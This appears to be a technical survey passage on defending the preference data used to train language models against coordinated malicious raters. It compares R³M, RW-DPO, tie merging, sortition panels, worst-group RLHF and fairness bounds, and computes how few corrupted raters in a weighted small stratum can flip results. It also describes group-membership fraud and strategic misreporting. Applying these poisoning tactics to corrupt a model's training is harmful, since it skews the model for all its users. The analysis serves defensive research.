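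Trim-K deletes the $K$ pairs with the largest potential damage, where $K$ is an assumed upper limit on the number of flipped labels. A softer version gives these pairs less weight instead. The guarantee covers any $K$ flips, including coordinated ones, and its error bound is the sum of two parts: the error from losing honest data and the error from flips among the remaining pairs. Without a defence, $K$ flips among $N$ pairs shift the average slope by at most the sum of the $K$ largest damage scores divided by $N$. The explicit form of the guarantee contains this same sum plus further terms, so it is never tighter than the undefended worst case. Trimming can still help when the deleted pairs contributed little, for instance because the model already predicted their labels with confidence.

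The theory gives every pair equal weight. If an analyst multiplied the damage scores by population-share weights and the feature differences were about equally long, the 20 raters in the targeted stratum would have the 20 highest scores. Deleting four pairs would leave 16 of these raters for the adversary to use, and deleting 20 would remove the whole stratum.

### How far the evidence for R³M goes

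Bukharin and colleagues let the wrong labels fall anywhere and allow them to be deliberate, but assume that they are few. Their theorem bounds the average squared error in the reward gaps by a constant times

$$\frac{4s + C\,m}{n}$$

where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels, $n$ the number of comparisons, $m$ the number of prompt–answer combinations and $C$ another constant. The error vanishes in a large data set only if the corrupted share of labels does too. The leading constant is at least 64, so with four corrupted labels in 1,000 the bound allows an average squared error of 1 from those labels alone. An error of 1 in a reward gap can turn an even contest into a 73% win rate.

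The theorem does not account for the extra weight that four raters in 1,000 carry in the targeted stratum, though they are sparse by head count. It also provides little evidence about the outlier term itself, because its penalty is $1/n$ in an objective that averages the losses, which is equivalent to $\kappa = 1$ for each comparison. Every label's pull is below 1, so every correction is zero and the fit is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

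The experiments are more informative. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on preferences computed from a known reward and then corrupted in three ways. The first made labels more likely to be wrong when the options were close. The second simulated a short-sighted judge who gave too much weight to the end of a sequence. The third reversed the clearest comparisons in each batch. R³M beat the standard method in 26 of 27 settings. For one robot, Hopper, in the hardest setting of the first kind of corruption, performance rose from 36% to 65% of what training on the true reward achieved.

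Reversing the clearest comparisons did the most damage. When a quarter of the labels were reversed this way, the three robots reached only 8% to 21% of full performance with the standard method and 16% to 26% with R³M. Bukharin and colleagues also tested language models, first with the original human labels and then with up to 20% of them flipped at random. R³M improved on DPO in both cases, but neither test confined the wrong labels to one group of raters.

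### Estimating the reliability of each label

A newer method can reverse a suspect label as well as discount it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1. With probability $\rho_i$, the rater reports the true preference, and otherwise the opposite:

$$P(\text{observed label}) = \rho_i\,q_i + (1-\rho_i)(1-q_i)$$

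At a reliability of 1, the comparison counts as it does in ordinary DPO. At 0.5, the probability is always 50%, so the label has no effect on training. Below 0.5, the label pushes the model towards the answer the rater rejected.

Each comparison has one label and one unknown reliability, so the data alone cannot determine them all. Luo and colleagues add a penalty that favours full reliability but levels off, which makes a complete reversal affordable when the evidence is strong. The procedure, called RW-DPO, works as follows:

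1. Train a model with ordinary DPO and compute each label's margin, the implied reward gap in favour of the answer that the rater picked.
2. Divide the margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation.
3. Lower the reliability of any label whose margin is below minus a chosen cut.
4. Retrain with the new reliabilities and repeat from the second step.

If the cut is 1 and a label lies two standard deviations on the wrong side, repeated updates reduce its reliability to 0 in the setting meant for recovering flipped labels. In a more cautious setting, its reliability settles at about 0.71. Even at that reliability, the label's pull on the model falls from 0.88 to 0.13 if the unscaled margin is also −2.

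The analyst faces the same choice about demographic weights as with R³M. If the weights multiply both the penalty and the likelihood, they don't affect a label's reliability, and the stratum keeps its advantage. If they multiply only the likelihood, the cut depends on the rater's weight. A cut of 1 for a rater of average weight becomes 0.30 in the targeted stratum and 1.05 outside it, so members of the stratum would come under suspicion for much smaller disagreements than other raters.

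### What a single label can reveal

Luo and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any method. Suppose the analyst knows the true reward gap $d$ and considers a label equally likely to be faithful or flipped. The best possible guess is still wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

When honest raters split 52–48 on a pair, a guess about whether a label was flipped is wrong 48% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. When the two answers' scores differ by 3, the error rate falls to about 5%. Identifying every flipped label among 1,000 requires score gaps of roughly 7 or more, where the better answer wins 99.9% of the time. False labels are therefore hardest to detect in close contests, which also take the fewest malicious raters to reverse.

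The guarantee for RW-DPO allows a fixed share of the labels to be wrong, even if the errors depend on the features. It assumes that the initial DPO fit points in nearly the right direction. Random flips in a symmetrical data set should meet this condition, because they shrink the coefficients without changing their direction. Flips that follow a pattern may violate it. If a minority of raters reverse exactly the labels on which the true preference disagrees with some rival preference, the reported labels match the rival. The initial fit then moves towards the rival, and the RW-DPO estimate stays close to that fit.

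Demographic weights can make this condition harder to meet because they give a coordinated group more influence over the initial fit. The risk is greatest for a feature that only the targeted stratum judges. Suppose 15 of the stratum's 20 raters are malicious. They are a small minority of the whole pool, but they outnumber the honest raters on that feature, so the initial coefficient has the wrong sign and the five honest raters appear unreliable.

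Luo and colleagues tested a related pattern in simulations with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, using flips that became more likely along a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features were skewed, these flips moved the fitted direction away from the true one. The angle between the two was 14 degrees for RW-DPO and 16 for DPO with 10% of labels flipped, and more than 58 degrees for both with 40% flipped. RW-DPO did much better when flips occurred only on clear comparisons, flagging 95% of the flips and fewer than 1% of the correct labels. The researchers had tuned every method on clean labels, which an analyst with a sabotaged pool may not have.

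They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, after randomly flipping some of the labels. They used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels. In the table, accuracy is the share of clean test labels that the trained model predicts correctly.

| Labels flipped | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, RW-DPO | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, RW-DPO |
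|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | – | – | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 31% | 11% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 31% | 11% | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 30% | 13% | 65.3% | 61.2% |

RW-DPO's win rates are impressive, but it also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so some of its advantage must come from something other than handling flipped labels. Its accuracy fell as its win rate rose, and accuracy is probably the more relevant measure for an auditor who wants to know what raters prefer. The consistency theory doesn't cover these runs, which used a setting that can discount labels but never reverse them.

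The flags would do little against a few malicious raters. If the detection rates with 10% of labels flipped also held for four false labels among 1,000, the method would flag about one of the four, along with 108 correct labels.

### Merging near-ties

A ranking can also withstand more corruption if it leaves close contests undecided. Goibert and colleagues let options with nearly equal support share a place in the combined ranking. Their algorithm, Downward Merge, takes a tolerance $\theta$ and a strict ranking, such as the Kemeny median. It can merge neighbouring groups only if every two options this would tie have a head-to-head share within $\theta$ of 50%. It merges the groups with the largest permitted difference from 50%, and repeats until no merger is possible.

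Starting with the largest difference gives the analyst more possible rankings. In one example, the strict order is A, B, C, D. B beats C with 52%, C beats D with 51%, and B beats D with 70%. With a tolerance of two points, Downward Merge ties B with C. A simpler rule that merges the closest options first would tie C with D, and could never tie only B and C. Tying all three would require a tolerance of 20 points because of the gap between B and D.

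Goibert and colleagues tested the algorithm on rankings of four options. When nearly all the raters held one of two rankings that differed only in the order of two neighbouring options, a tolerance of five points made the result more robust, so that even small changes required almost the maximum corruption. The merged ranking described the raters' views nearly as well as the strict one. Results were similar for randomly generated distributions. Merging made no difference when almost everyone agreed or when the raters were close to indifferent among all possible rankings.

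Two features of the test favour merging. The distance measure doesn't count attacks that only break a tie, so changing "A and B tied" to "B first" counts as no change. Goibert and colleagues also expect their numerical search to overestimate how much corruption an attack requires. However, their definition of breakdown doesn't rely on errors being random or independent.

For two options, the effect of a five-point tolerance is easy to count. A 52–48 result becomes a tie, and B comes out ahead only if A's share falls below 45%. The counts assume that every malicious rater would honestly have voted for A, and that the adversary uses the targeted stratum wherever the pool is weighted:

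| Weighting | Reverse a strict 52–48 | Put B ahead despite the tolerance | Turn a 56–44 lead into a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 71 | 10 |
| Population shares | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Equal voice | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Merging roughly triples the number of raters needed for a reversal, but the targeted stratum keeps its advantage. Merging also creates a new weak point at the edge of the tolerance, where two raters in the stratum can erase a 56–44 lead. To guarantee that the stratum can't reverse an order by itself, the tolerance would have to equal the stratum's share of the weight. That would make every result closer than 60–40 a tie under population shares, and every result a tie under equal voice.

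### Coordinated raters and honest dissent

Unlike merging, the likelihood methods require a judgement about who is wrong, usually based on disagreement with the fitted model. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that approaches which treat disagreement as noise assume a single true label behind every judgement. An honest group with unusual preferences violates that assumption.

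In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapt DPO to image generators and define "minority samples" to include both mistakes and valid but uncommon tastes. In one example, 18 of 25 people preferred one picture and seven the other. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, gives less weight to labels that successive versions of the model contradict or predict inconsistently. This may suit a developer who wants to match majority taste, but it works against demographic weighting. Multiplying the weights of the targeted stratum's labels by 0.18 would cancel the whole weight ratio of 5.4.

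R³M can unintentionally have a similar effect. Suppose all 20 raters in the targeted stratum prefer B, while 90% of the others prefer A. With strata weighted by population share, A's weighted share is 81%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reproduces it. R³M's predicted share rises to 88% with the scaled penalty of 0.5 and to 93% with the common penalty of 0.0005. The second figure exceeds the 90% among the other raters because the cap also reduces the influence of the dissenters among them. These figures are the same whether the 20 raters are honest or bribed.

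Adding the stratum's preferences to the model, for instance through separate coefficients for its members, would make the honest labels less surprising. It would do the same for the labels of a coordinated group, since both groups agree among themselves. Random flips, by contrast, leave each false label at odds with similar comparisons. A method can therefore perform well against them and still fail against a group. The sources differ in how much of this they test:

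| Source | False labels the theory allows | False labels in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Any pattern, if few | Mostly in close pairs, short-sighted, in the clearest pairs, random |
| Yang and colleagues | Any $K$ flips | Several label-flip attacks |
| Luo and colleagues | Any pattern that leaves the initial fit pointing the right way | Simulations: random, tied to a feature, clear pairs only. Language model: random only |
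| Zhang and colleagues | – | Random flips, and the original labels |
| Goibert and colleagues | Any change within a budget | Numerical search for the worst change |

Even honest mistakes are rarely independent. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Zhang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that real minority labels are spread unevenly, unlike their simulated ones. If raters in the targeted stratum ask about subjects that other raters find ambiguous, the stratum's labels may look unreliable for that reason alone.

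Following the same rater across many comparisons provides more evidence than judging each label separately. Suppose a rater reverses every preference on pairs with a true gap of 1. A single label leaves a 27% chance of misjudging the rater, but ten labels typically give odds of about 100 to 1 that the rater is reversing them. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) applies this idea to Community Notes, where social media users rate notes that add context to posts. The model estimates each rater's quality after allowing for ideology. In one test, the researchers corrupted 1,000 randomly chosen raters from a pool of 172,780 who had each rated at least 50 notes. The model scored a randomly chosen honest rater above a randomly chosen corrupted one 96% of the time.

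The corrupted raters in that test voted by ideology, voted at random or called every note helpful, without coordinating. A saboteur who answers dishonestly only when comparing A with B would build up a good record and still influence that comparison. An honest rater from a small group with different preferences could end up with a bad record.

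## Limiting the weights and what that costs the small group

Robust averages and outlier terms reduce the influence of malicious raters in the targeted stratum mainly by reducing the influence of the whole stratum. An analyst can make the same tradeoff more openly by changing the weights, which at least makes it easy to calculate how much influence the stratum loses.

### A cap at twice the average weight

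Capping every weight in the standing example at twice the average cuts the weight of each of the 20 raters in the targeted stratum from 0.005 to 0.002. The analyst then spreads the freed weight evenly over the other 980 raters. Dividing all the capped weights by their new total would be simpler, but it would raise the 20 raters' weights to 0.0021, above the cap. With the cap, shifting a vote share by 0.02 takes ten malicious raters instead of four.

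The stratum's share of the weight falls from 10% to 4%. Let $P$ be the full share, $P'$ the capped share and $d$ the gap between the stratum's mean and everyone else's. The cap adds a bias of

$$(P - P')\,d$$

If 75% of the stratum and 25% of the others prefer A, the gap is 0.5. A's share should be 30%, but the capped weights put it at 27%. This three-point bias is larger than the two-point manipulation the cap is meant to make harder. The bias remains even if every rater is honest, and a larger pool with the same proportions wouldn't reduce it.

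A cap can still be worthwhile if enough of the stratum is malicious. Suppose $k$ of its $m$ raters switch their votes in the same direction as the bias. The total error is

$$\text{full weights: } \frac{k}{m}P \qquad\qquad \text{capped weights: } \frac{k}{m}P' + (P-P')\,d$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that the cap reduces the error only if $k/m > d$. With a gap of 0.5, more than ten of the 20 raters must be malicious, which is enough to push the stratum's apparent mean past the majority's. With a gap of 0.05, the cap helps once two are malicious. If the malicious raters push against the bias, the two errors partly cancel, but in the 75–25 example four of them would still leave an error of 2.2 points with the cap and 2 points without it.

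Capping the weights is less worthwhile for a feature that only the targeted stratum judges. Six of the feature's 15 supporters must be malicious to reverse the sign of its coefficient in a reward model, whatever the weighting, so a cap doesn't raise that number. With a ridge strength of 0.01, the cap also lowers the coefficient from 0.74 to about 0.5, further from the honest value of 1.10.

Sana and colleagues mention clipped weights as a way to control variance in their system, but they report no results for them.

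### Merging strata and recruiting more raters

Merging the targeted stratum with a similar one also lowers its raters' weights. Suppose a neighbouring stratum has 196 raters and represents 18% of the population. The merged stratum has 216 raters who share 28% of the weight, or 0.13% each, and the shift count rises to 16. The original 20 raters now carry only 2.6% of the weight. The rest of their weight goes to the other 196, so the bias depends on how far apart the two groups' means are. It is 0.007 if the means differ by 0.1, and 0.037 if they differ by 0.5. Wider age groups would have reduced the weight of the 19-year-old in the USC/Los Angeles Times poll in the same way.

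Recruiting more raters from the stratum avoids the bias. If it has 100 raters instead of 20, each needs a weight of only 0.10/100 = 0.001 to represent a tenth of the population.

| Remedy | Weight of each targeted rater | Stratum's share of the weight | Raters needed to shift the share by 0.02 | Bias if the means differ by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full population shares | 0.5% | 10% | 4 | 0 |
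| Cap at three times the average | 0.3% | 6% | 7 | 0.02 |
| Cap at twice the average | 0.2% | 4% | 10 | 0.03 |
| Merge with a neighbouring stratum | 0.13% | 2.6% | 16 | 0.037 |
| No demographic weights | 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 0.04 |
| Recruit 100 raters in place of 20 | 0.1% | 10% | 20 | 0 |

Recruitment protects against an adversary who controls a fixed number of people, but not against one who controls a fixed fraction of everyone who signs up. If four of the original 20 raters are malicious, they carry 2% of the weight. If a fifth of the 80 new recruits are malicious too, the stratum has 20 malicious raters in 100, who also carry 2%. False claims to belong to small groups are common in opt-in surveys, so a hurried recruitment drive could raise the corrupted weight. It would reach 2.8% if 24 of the 80 recruits were malicious. The extra raters are therefore most useful if the developer can check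 who they are.

### A lottery for places on a panel

Sana and colleagues instead borrow sortition from citizens' assemblies in Democratic Preference Optimization, a system they published in February 2026. Organisers of these assemblies choose members by lottery and use quotas to make the group resemble the public.

The raters come from PRISM, a data set in which people from several countries talked to language models, scored the answers and gave demographic details. The target population is American adults. Quotas are set separately for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, so a panel can have the right shares of young people and Black people but the wrong share of young Black people. Each category must come within a tenth of its population share, so a group that makes up 20% of adults must fill between 18% and 22% of the seats. From the 1,394 raters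 with usable preferences, the largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

Many different panels can meet the quotas. An algorithm called LEXIMIN sets the probability of drawing each panel. It maximizes the lowest selection probability among the raters, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with identical recorded attributes have the same probability of selection.

Let $\pi_i$ be rater $i$'s chance of selection and $L_i$ the average training loss over that rater's comparisons. The Hard Panel method draws one panel $S$ and trains only on its members' preferences. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone and uses the chances as weights:

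$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i \in S} L_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

Every panel has 145 seats, so the chances add up to 145 and the Soft Panel weights add up to 1. Averaging the Hard Panel objective over all possible draws replaces each rater's presence or absence with $\pi_i$, which gives exactly the Soft Panel objective.

### How much a panel member weighs

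A rater's weight in the Soft Panel is $\pi_i/145$. The chance $\pi_i$ is at most 1, so no weight exceeds 1/145, or 0.69%. In the unweighted pool, each rater would have a weight of 1/1,394, or 0.072%. The largest possible weight in the Soft Panel is therefore about 9.6 times the unweighted one.

Unlike a cap, this ceiling doesn't reduce any group's share. In the standing example, a panel of 145 would need 14.5 members from the targeted stratum on average. Each of the stratum's 20 raters would have a 72.5% chance of selection and a weight of 0.725/145 = 0.005, the same as under population shares. With exact quotas, the panel could grow to 200 seats. All 20 raters would then sit on every panel, and each one's weight would equal the ceiling of 1/200. If the stratum had only one rater, the largest panel would have ten seats, and that rater would hold a tenth of the weight. The ceiling is therefore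 loosest for groups with the fewest raters. Sana and colleagues chose the largest feasible panel, so some of their raters with rare attributes are probably close to the ceiling.

In the Hard Panel, each selected rater holds 1/145 of the weight and everyone else holds none. Three members can shift a vote by 0.02, which would take 28 raters in the unweighted pool, but the adversary must first get three people onto the panel. Suppose he controls 28 of the 1,394 raters, each with the average selection chance of about 10%. In the Soft Panel, they are certain to carry 2% of the weight. In the Hard Panel, they get 2.9 seats on average, and the chance that they get at least three is about 57% if the selections are roughly independent.

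The lottery gives less protection against raters with scarce attributes, whose chances of selection are high. In the standing example, a rater from the majority has a 13% chance of a seat on a panel of 145, but could raise it to 69% by falsely claiming to belong to the targeted stratum. Sana and colleagues drew their panel from people who had already given their preferences, so nobody could have known in advance whom to bribe. A developer who draws the panel before collecting preferences would have to keep the list of members secret.

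The paper does not test malicious raters. These counts follow from its formulas on the assumption that the outcome is a weighted vote, which is only roughly true of a trained language model.

### What the panels achieved

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes with direct preference optimisation. They compared the two panel methods with training on all the raters, training on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM marks as representative of the United States, and no training. They measured the results against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, which produced 15,000 rankings.

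The Hard Panel came first at every model size, followed by the American subset, the Soft Panel, the full pool and the untrained model. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the Hard Panel's answers beat the full pool's in 61.8% of comparisons and the American subset's in 57.6%. The Soft Panel's answers beat the full pool's in 52.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The Soft Panel's advantage over the full pool roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest.

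The Soft Panel objective is the average of all possible Hard Panel objectives, so better representation can't easily explain why one Hard Panel draw did so much better than the Soft Panel. Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Repetition may also have helped. Every model received the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel run used each comparison about 20 times, while the full-pool run used each one twice. Shorter training for the Hard Panel narrowed the gaps slightly and left the order unchanged, but it still involved far more repetition than the full-pool run.

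The clearest evidence that the weights themselves help is therefore the Soft Panel's 52%, a small gain over the same raters without weights. This evidence is also limited because an automated judge did all the ranking and only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States.

### Weights that rise with the loss

Weights based on census shares or selection chances are fixed before training. Other methods adjust the weights during training to help whichever group the model performs worst for, so a malicious group can increase its own weight.

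One such method comes from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on raters' preferences.) They minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. At each step, the algorithm samples a comparison, finds its loss $\ell$ and updates the weight $\alpha_g$ of the rater's group:

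$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big)$$

It then rescales all the group weights to sum to 1 and trains the model on the comparison, using the new weight. Here $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ the number of comparisons and $N_g$ the number from group $g$. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for sampling small groups less often. Before rescaling, the logarithm of a group's weight therefore rises on average by $\eta$ times the group's loss at each step. If one group's loss stays 0.1 above another's and $\eta$ is 0.01, the ratio of their weights doubles about every 700 steps.

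When all raters are honest, a high loss may mean the model neglects a group. But false or random labels also produce a high loss, and training can't always reduce it. A single contest between A and B shows how much control this can give a small group. Suppose the model must make one prediction for everyone, and both groups prefer A. The prediction that minimises the worse group's loss is the vote share of whichever group is closer to an even split. If the groups prefer different options, that prediction is 50%.

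If 70% of each stratum in the standing example prefers A, the worst-group prediction is also 70%. When four raters in the targeted stratum switch to B, the stratum splits 10–10 and the prediction drops to 50%. The same four would lower a vote weighted by population share by only two points, because the stratum would have a tenth of the weight instead of all of it. More switches can't push the prediction below 50% and put B ahead, because the majority would then have the higher loss.

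Ramesh and colleagues reduce this problem by including the rater's group in the prompt. The model can then make different predictions for different groups, so a corrupted group need not distort the predictions for the others. However, its persistent loss would still draw weight away from them. Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-served groups on global opinion data, but they acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and hurt average performance. They also consider a compromise between the worst-case and average objectives.

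Outliers have caused this kind of trouble in ordinary classification. *DORO* (2021) points out that methods that focus on the worst part of the training data focus on the part with the most outliers. On COMPAS, a data set on criminal reoffending, the accuracy of these methods was low and unstable during training. Removing suspected outliers made it high and stable, and then flipping 20% of the labels brought the problem back. *Contextures* (2025) reports that on the original data, two such methods did worse than ordinary training even for the worst-served of four groups defined by race and sex. Some of the "outliers" could have been valid but unusual cases, just as unusual ratings in preference data could come from an honest minority.

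### Gaining by appearing worse off

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) defines the worst-served group by its reward instead of its loss. It fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the running example, 11 malicious raters would outvote the honest members of the targeted stratum and largely determine its reward model. If that reward model gave most answers low scores, training would focus on raising those scores.

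A theorem about a simpler setting suggests that this incentive is hard to remove. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025) studies votes on projects that people may not want near them. It proves that any method that always minimises the burden on the worst-off voter can reward voters for objecting to projects they don't actually mind. The paper also shows that finding a successful lie can be computationally very hard, but this is weak protection for a preference pool, because an adversary can probably do damage without finding the best possible lie.

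Worst-group training may not serve an honest minority well either. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found in its tests that the minority's scores under MaxMin-RLHF fell as its share of the data shrank. A reward model that learns from very few people predicts their group's preferences poorly, however much weight the training gives that group.

### Keeping adaptive weights within limits

A designer can limit how far the weights move. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shifts training towards the combinations of objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, on which a model performs worst. It keeps the parameters of that shift within a fixed range, which spreads the worst case over neighbouring combinations instead of a single one. The method weights objectives, not groups of raters, but the same idea could apply to groups. If the targeted stratum's weight could vary only between 5% and 20%,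 each of its 20 raters would have at most 1% of the total weight, and shifting a vote by 0.02 would take two of them.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves a limit on what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences to a system that picks answers at random, with probabilities meant to reflect the size of the group behind each answer. A group with a share $w$ of the population can raise the probability of its favourite answer to at most $(w+1)/2$, or 55% for a tenth of the population. This limit prevents complete control by a small group, but it is far above the group's proportional share.

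Other adaptive methods do the opposite and give more weight to participants with low loss. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) choose weights that minimise the total loss across participants who train a shared model. They cap each weight and limit how many participants can have any weight at all. Participants whose updates conflict with the rest tend to lose their weight. In a test on handwritten digits with 40% malicious participants, the method suppressed the malicious ones while the honest ones kept stable weights. If a similar rule could exclude 20 raters, it might exclude the entire targeted stratum when its members honestly disagreed with everyone else. Rules that reward high loss carry a different risk, because they can give more weight to a corrupted group.

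Researchers have begun to combine worst-case training with protection against corrupted data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) does so for distributions close to the training data, but not for groups of raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists strategic raters and poisoned feedback as an open problem. One remedy it suggests is to model the differences between raters explicitly, so that attackers can't exploit an average.

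### Fairness constraints under malicious noise

The closest formal results concern classifiers that must treat two groups equally. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, mark each training example with probability $\alpha$ and let an adversary change the marked examples' features, labels and recorded groups arbitrarily. The adversary knows the learning method and all the data.

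One of their fairness measures is demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive decisions in both groups. Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the data and $P_1$ the larger group's. Konstantinov and Lampert construct problems in which, for any learning method, the adversary has at least an even chance of increasing the gap between the groups by

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\ 1\Big\}$$

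compared with the best available classifier. The proof uses two populations for which different classifiers are best. The adversary makes their training data look identical, so any method must choose wrongly for at least one of them, however much data it has. In a related construction, the classifier is as accurate as possible but still unfair by $\alpha/(2P_0)$, up to a maximum of 1. An accuracy check would not reveal that attack.

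Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that simple methods come within a constant factor of these limits when the data set is large. Equal opportunity, which compares decisions only among people who deserve a positive one, has similar limits. They replace $P_0$ with the fraction of the whole data set made up of deserving members of whichever group has fewer of them. This fraction can't be larger than $P_0$.

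Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, use nearly the same adversary, who controls a random fraction $\alpha$ of the examples as they arrive. They show that he can change a group's measured rate of positive decisions by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha}$$

where $r$ is the group's share of the data. With 2% of the examples corrupted, the two formulas give:

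| Smaller group's share of the data | Largest change in its measured rate | Added unfairness in the constructed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 10% | 17 points | 11 points |
| 2% | 51 points | 52 points |

Blum and colleagues then let the classifier make some decisions at random. With a chosen probability, it ignores the features and gives a positive answer at a set rate, which may differ between groups. This allows the learner to correct a distorted rate without switching to a completely different classifier. How much accuracy the adversary can still destroy depends on the fairness constraint:

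| Constraint | What must be equal across groups | Accuracy loss with randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of positive decisions | Order of $\alpha$ |
| Equal opportunity | Share of deserving cases accepted | Order of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Equalised odds | Shares of deserving and undeserving cases accepted | Constant |
| Predictive parity | Share of positive decisions that are correct | Constant |

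A constant loss means that even a tiny $\alpha$ can do serious damage if the smaller group is tiny too. If that group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the adversary can add a copy of each of the group's examples with the opposite label, making it impossible to learn which members deserve a positive decision. Under equalised odds, the classifier must then do just as badly on the larger group. If half of each group deserves a positive decision, the error rate is 50% for both groups. Blum and colleagues also list minimax error, the classification counterpart of worst-group training, among the constraints with a constant loss.

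The result for demographic parity protects the small group less than it seems to. The overall loss is small because a large distortion affects few people. If a group makes up 2% of the data, correcting its measured rate may mean overwriting half of its decisions, which is only 1% of all decisions. Randomisation recovers overall accuracy, but the theorem requires only that the classifier look fair on the corrupted data and doesn't guarantee fair treatment on clean data.

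### From classifiers to preferences

Group size plays the same role in both settings. Four malicious raters in a pool of 1,000 correspond to $\alpha$ = 0.004, and the targeted stratum has $r$ = 0.02. The formula from Blum and colleagues gives a maximum change of 16.7 points in the stratum's rate. This is practically the same as when four new raters join 20 honest ones, since the new raters would hold 4/24 of the stratum's weight. If strata are weighted by their population shares, a tenth of that change reaches the overall estimate. The random choice of examples gives little protection in either setting if the adversary can also falsify group membership, because he can move whatever he controls into the small group.

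The theorems also help explain why some demographic corrections are riskier than others. Post-stratification limits a stratum's effect to its share of the weight, here 10%. A rule that requires equal results for every group has no such limit, because damage to a small group forces changes in how the model treats everyone else. Worst-group training is closer to an equal-results rule than to post-stratification.

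The numerical bounds don't apply to a preference pool, because they compare a classifier with correct labels on clean data, and a pool has no correct answer apart from what honest raters want. The lower bounds describe specially constructed problems, so a typical pool may be much less fragile. In both papers, the corrupted examples are also chosen at random. Konstantinov and Lampert note that an adversary who could choose them would be stronger, and an adversary who replaces selected members of the targeted stratum can do this. Their conclusion that provably fair models may require strict data collection applies at least as well to raters.

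### The case for full weights and the case for caps

The best argument for full weights compares a certain cost with an uncertain one. A cap biases the result on every question where the small group differs from the others, whether or not anyone attacks. Suppose the auditor puts the chance of an attack by $k$ of the stratum's $m$ raters at $Q$, and assumes that they would push in the direction of the bias. The cap then lowers the expected error only if

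$$Q\,\frac{k}{m} > d$$

With a one-in-ten chance that four of the 20 raters are malicious, the left side is 0.02, so the cap helps only if the stratum's mean is within two percentage points of everyone else's. For a gap that small, weighting by population share changes the estimate by less than 0.2 points, and the analyst could drop the weights. Where the weights matter, the cap would reduce the honest members' influence on the estimate to guard against an attack that probably isn't happening.

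The best argument for caps is that the same weights are used for many questions. An adversary can choose which result to attack, and the auditor may care more about the largest error than the average one. Suppose the auditor is worried about four malicious raters on a question where the strata agree, and about a question with no attack where the strata means differ by 0.5. With full weights, the error could reach 2 points in the first case. With a cap at twice the average weight, it could reach 3 points in the second. A cap at about 3.6 times the average weight limits the error to 1.4 points in either case. But if both problems arise on the same question, the errors could add up to 2.9 points.

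Capping weights is most justified in strata with only one or two raters, where full weights are unreliable even if everyone is honest. If one rater represents a tenth of the population and is equally likely to vote for A or B, that vote alone adds a typical random error of 5 points at full weight. A cap at twice the average weight nearly eliminates this error, and it adds less than 5 points of bias unless the group's mean differs from everyone else's by more than about 0.5. With 20 raters in the stratum, their votes add only 1.1 points of random error at full weight, and the same cap adds more bias than that if the means differ by more than about 0.2.
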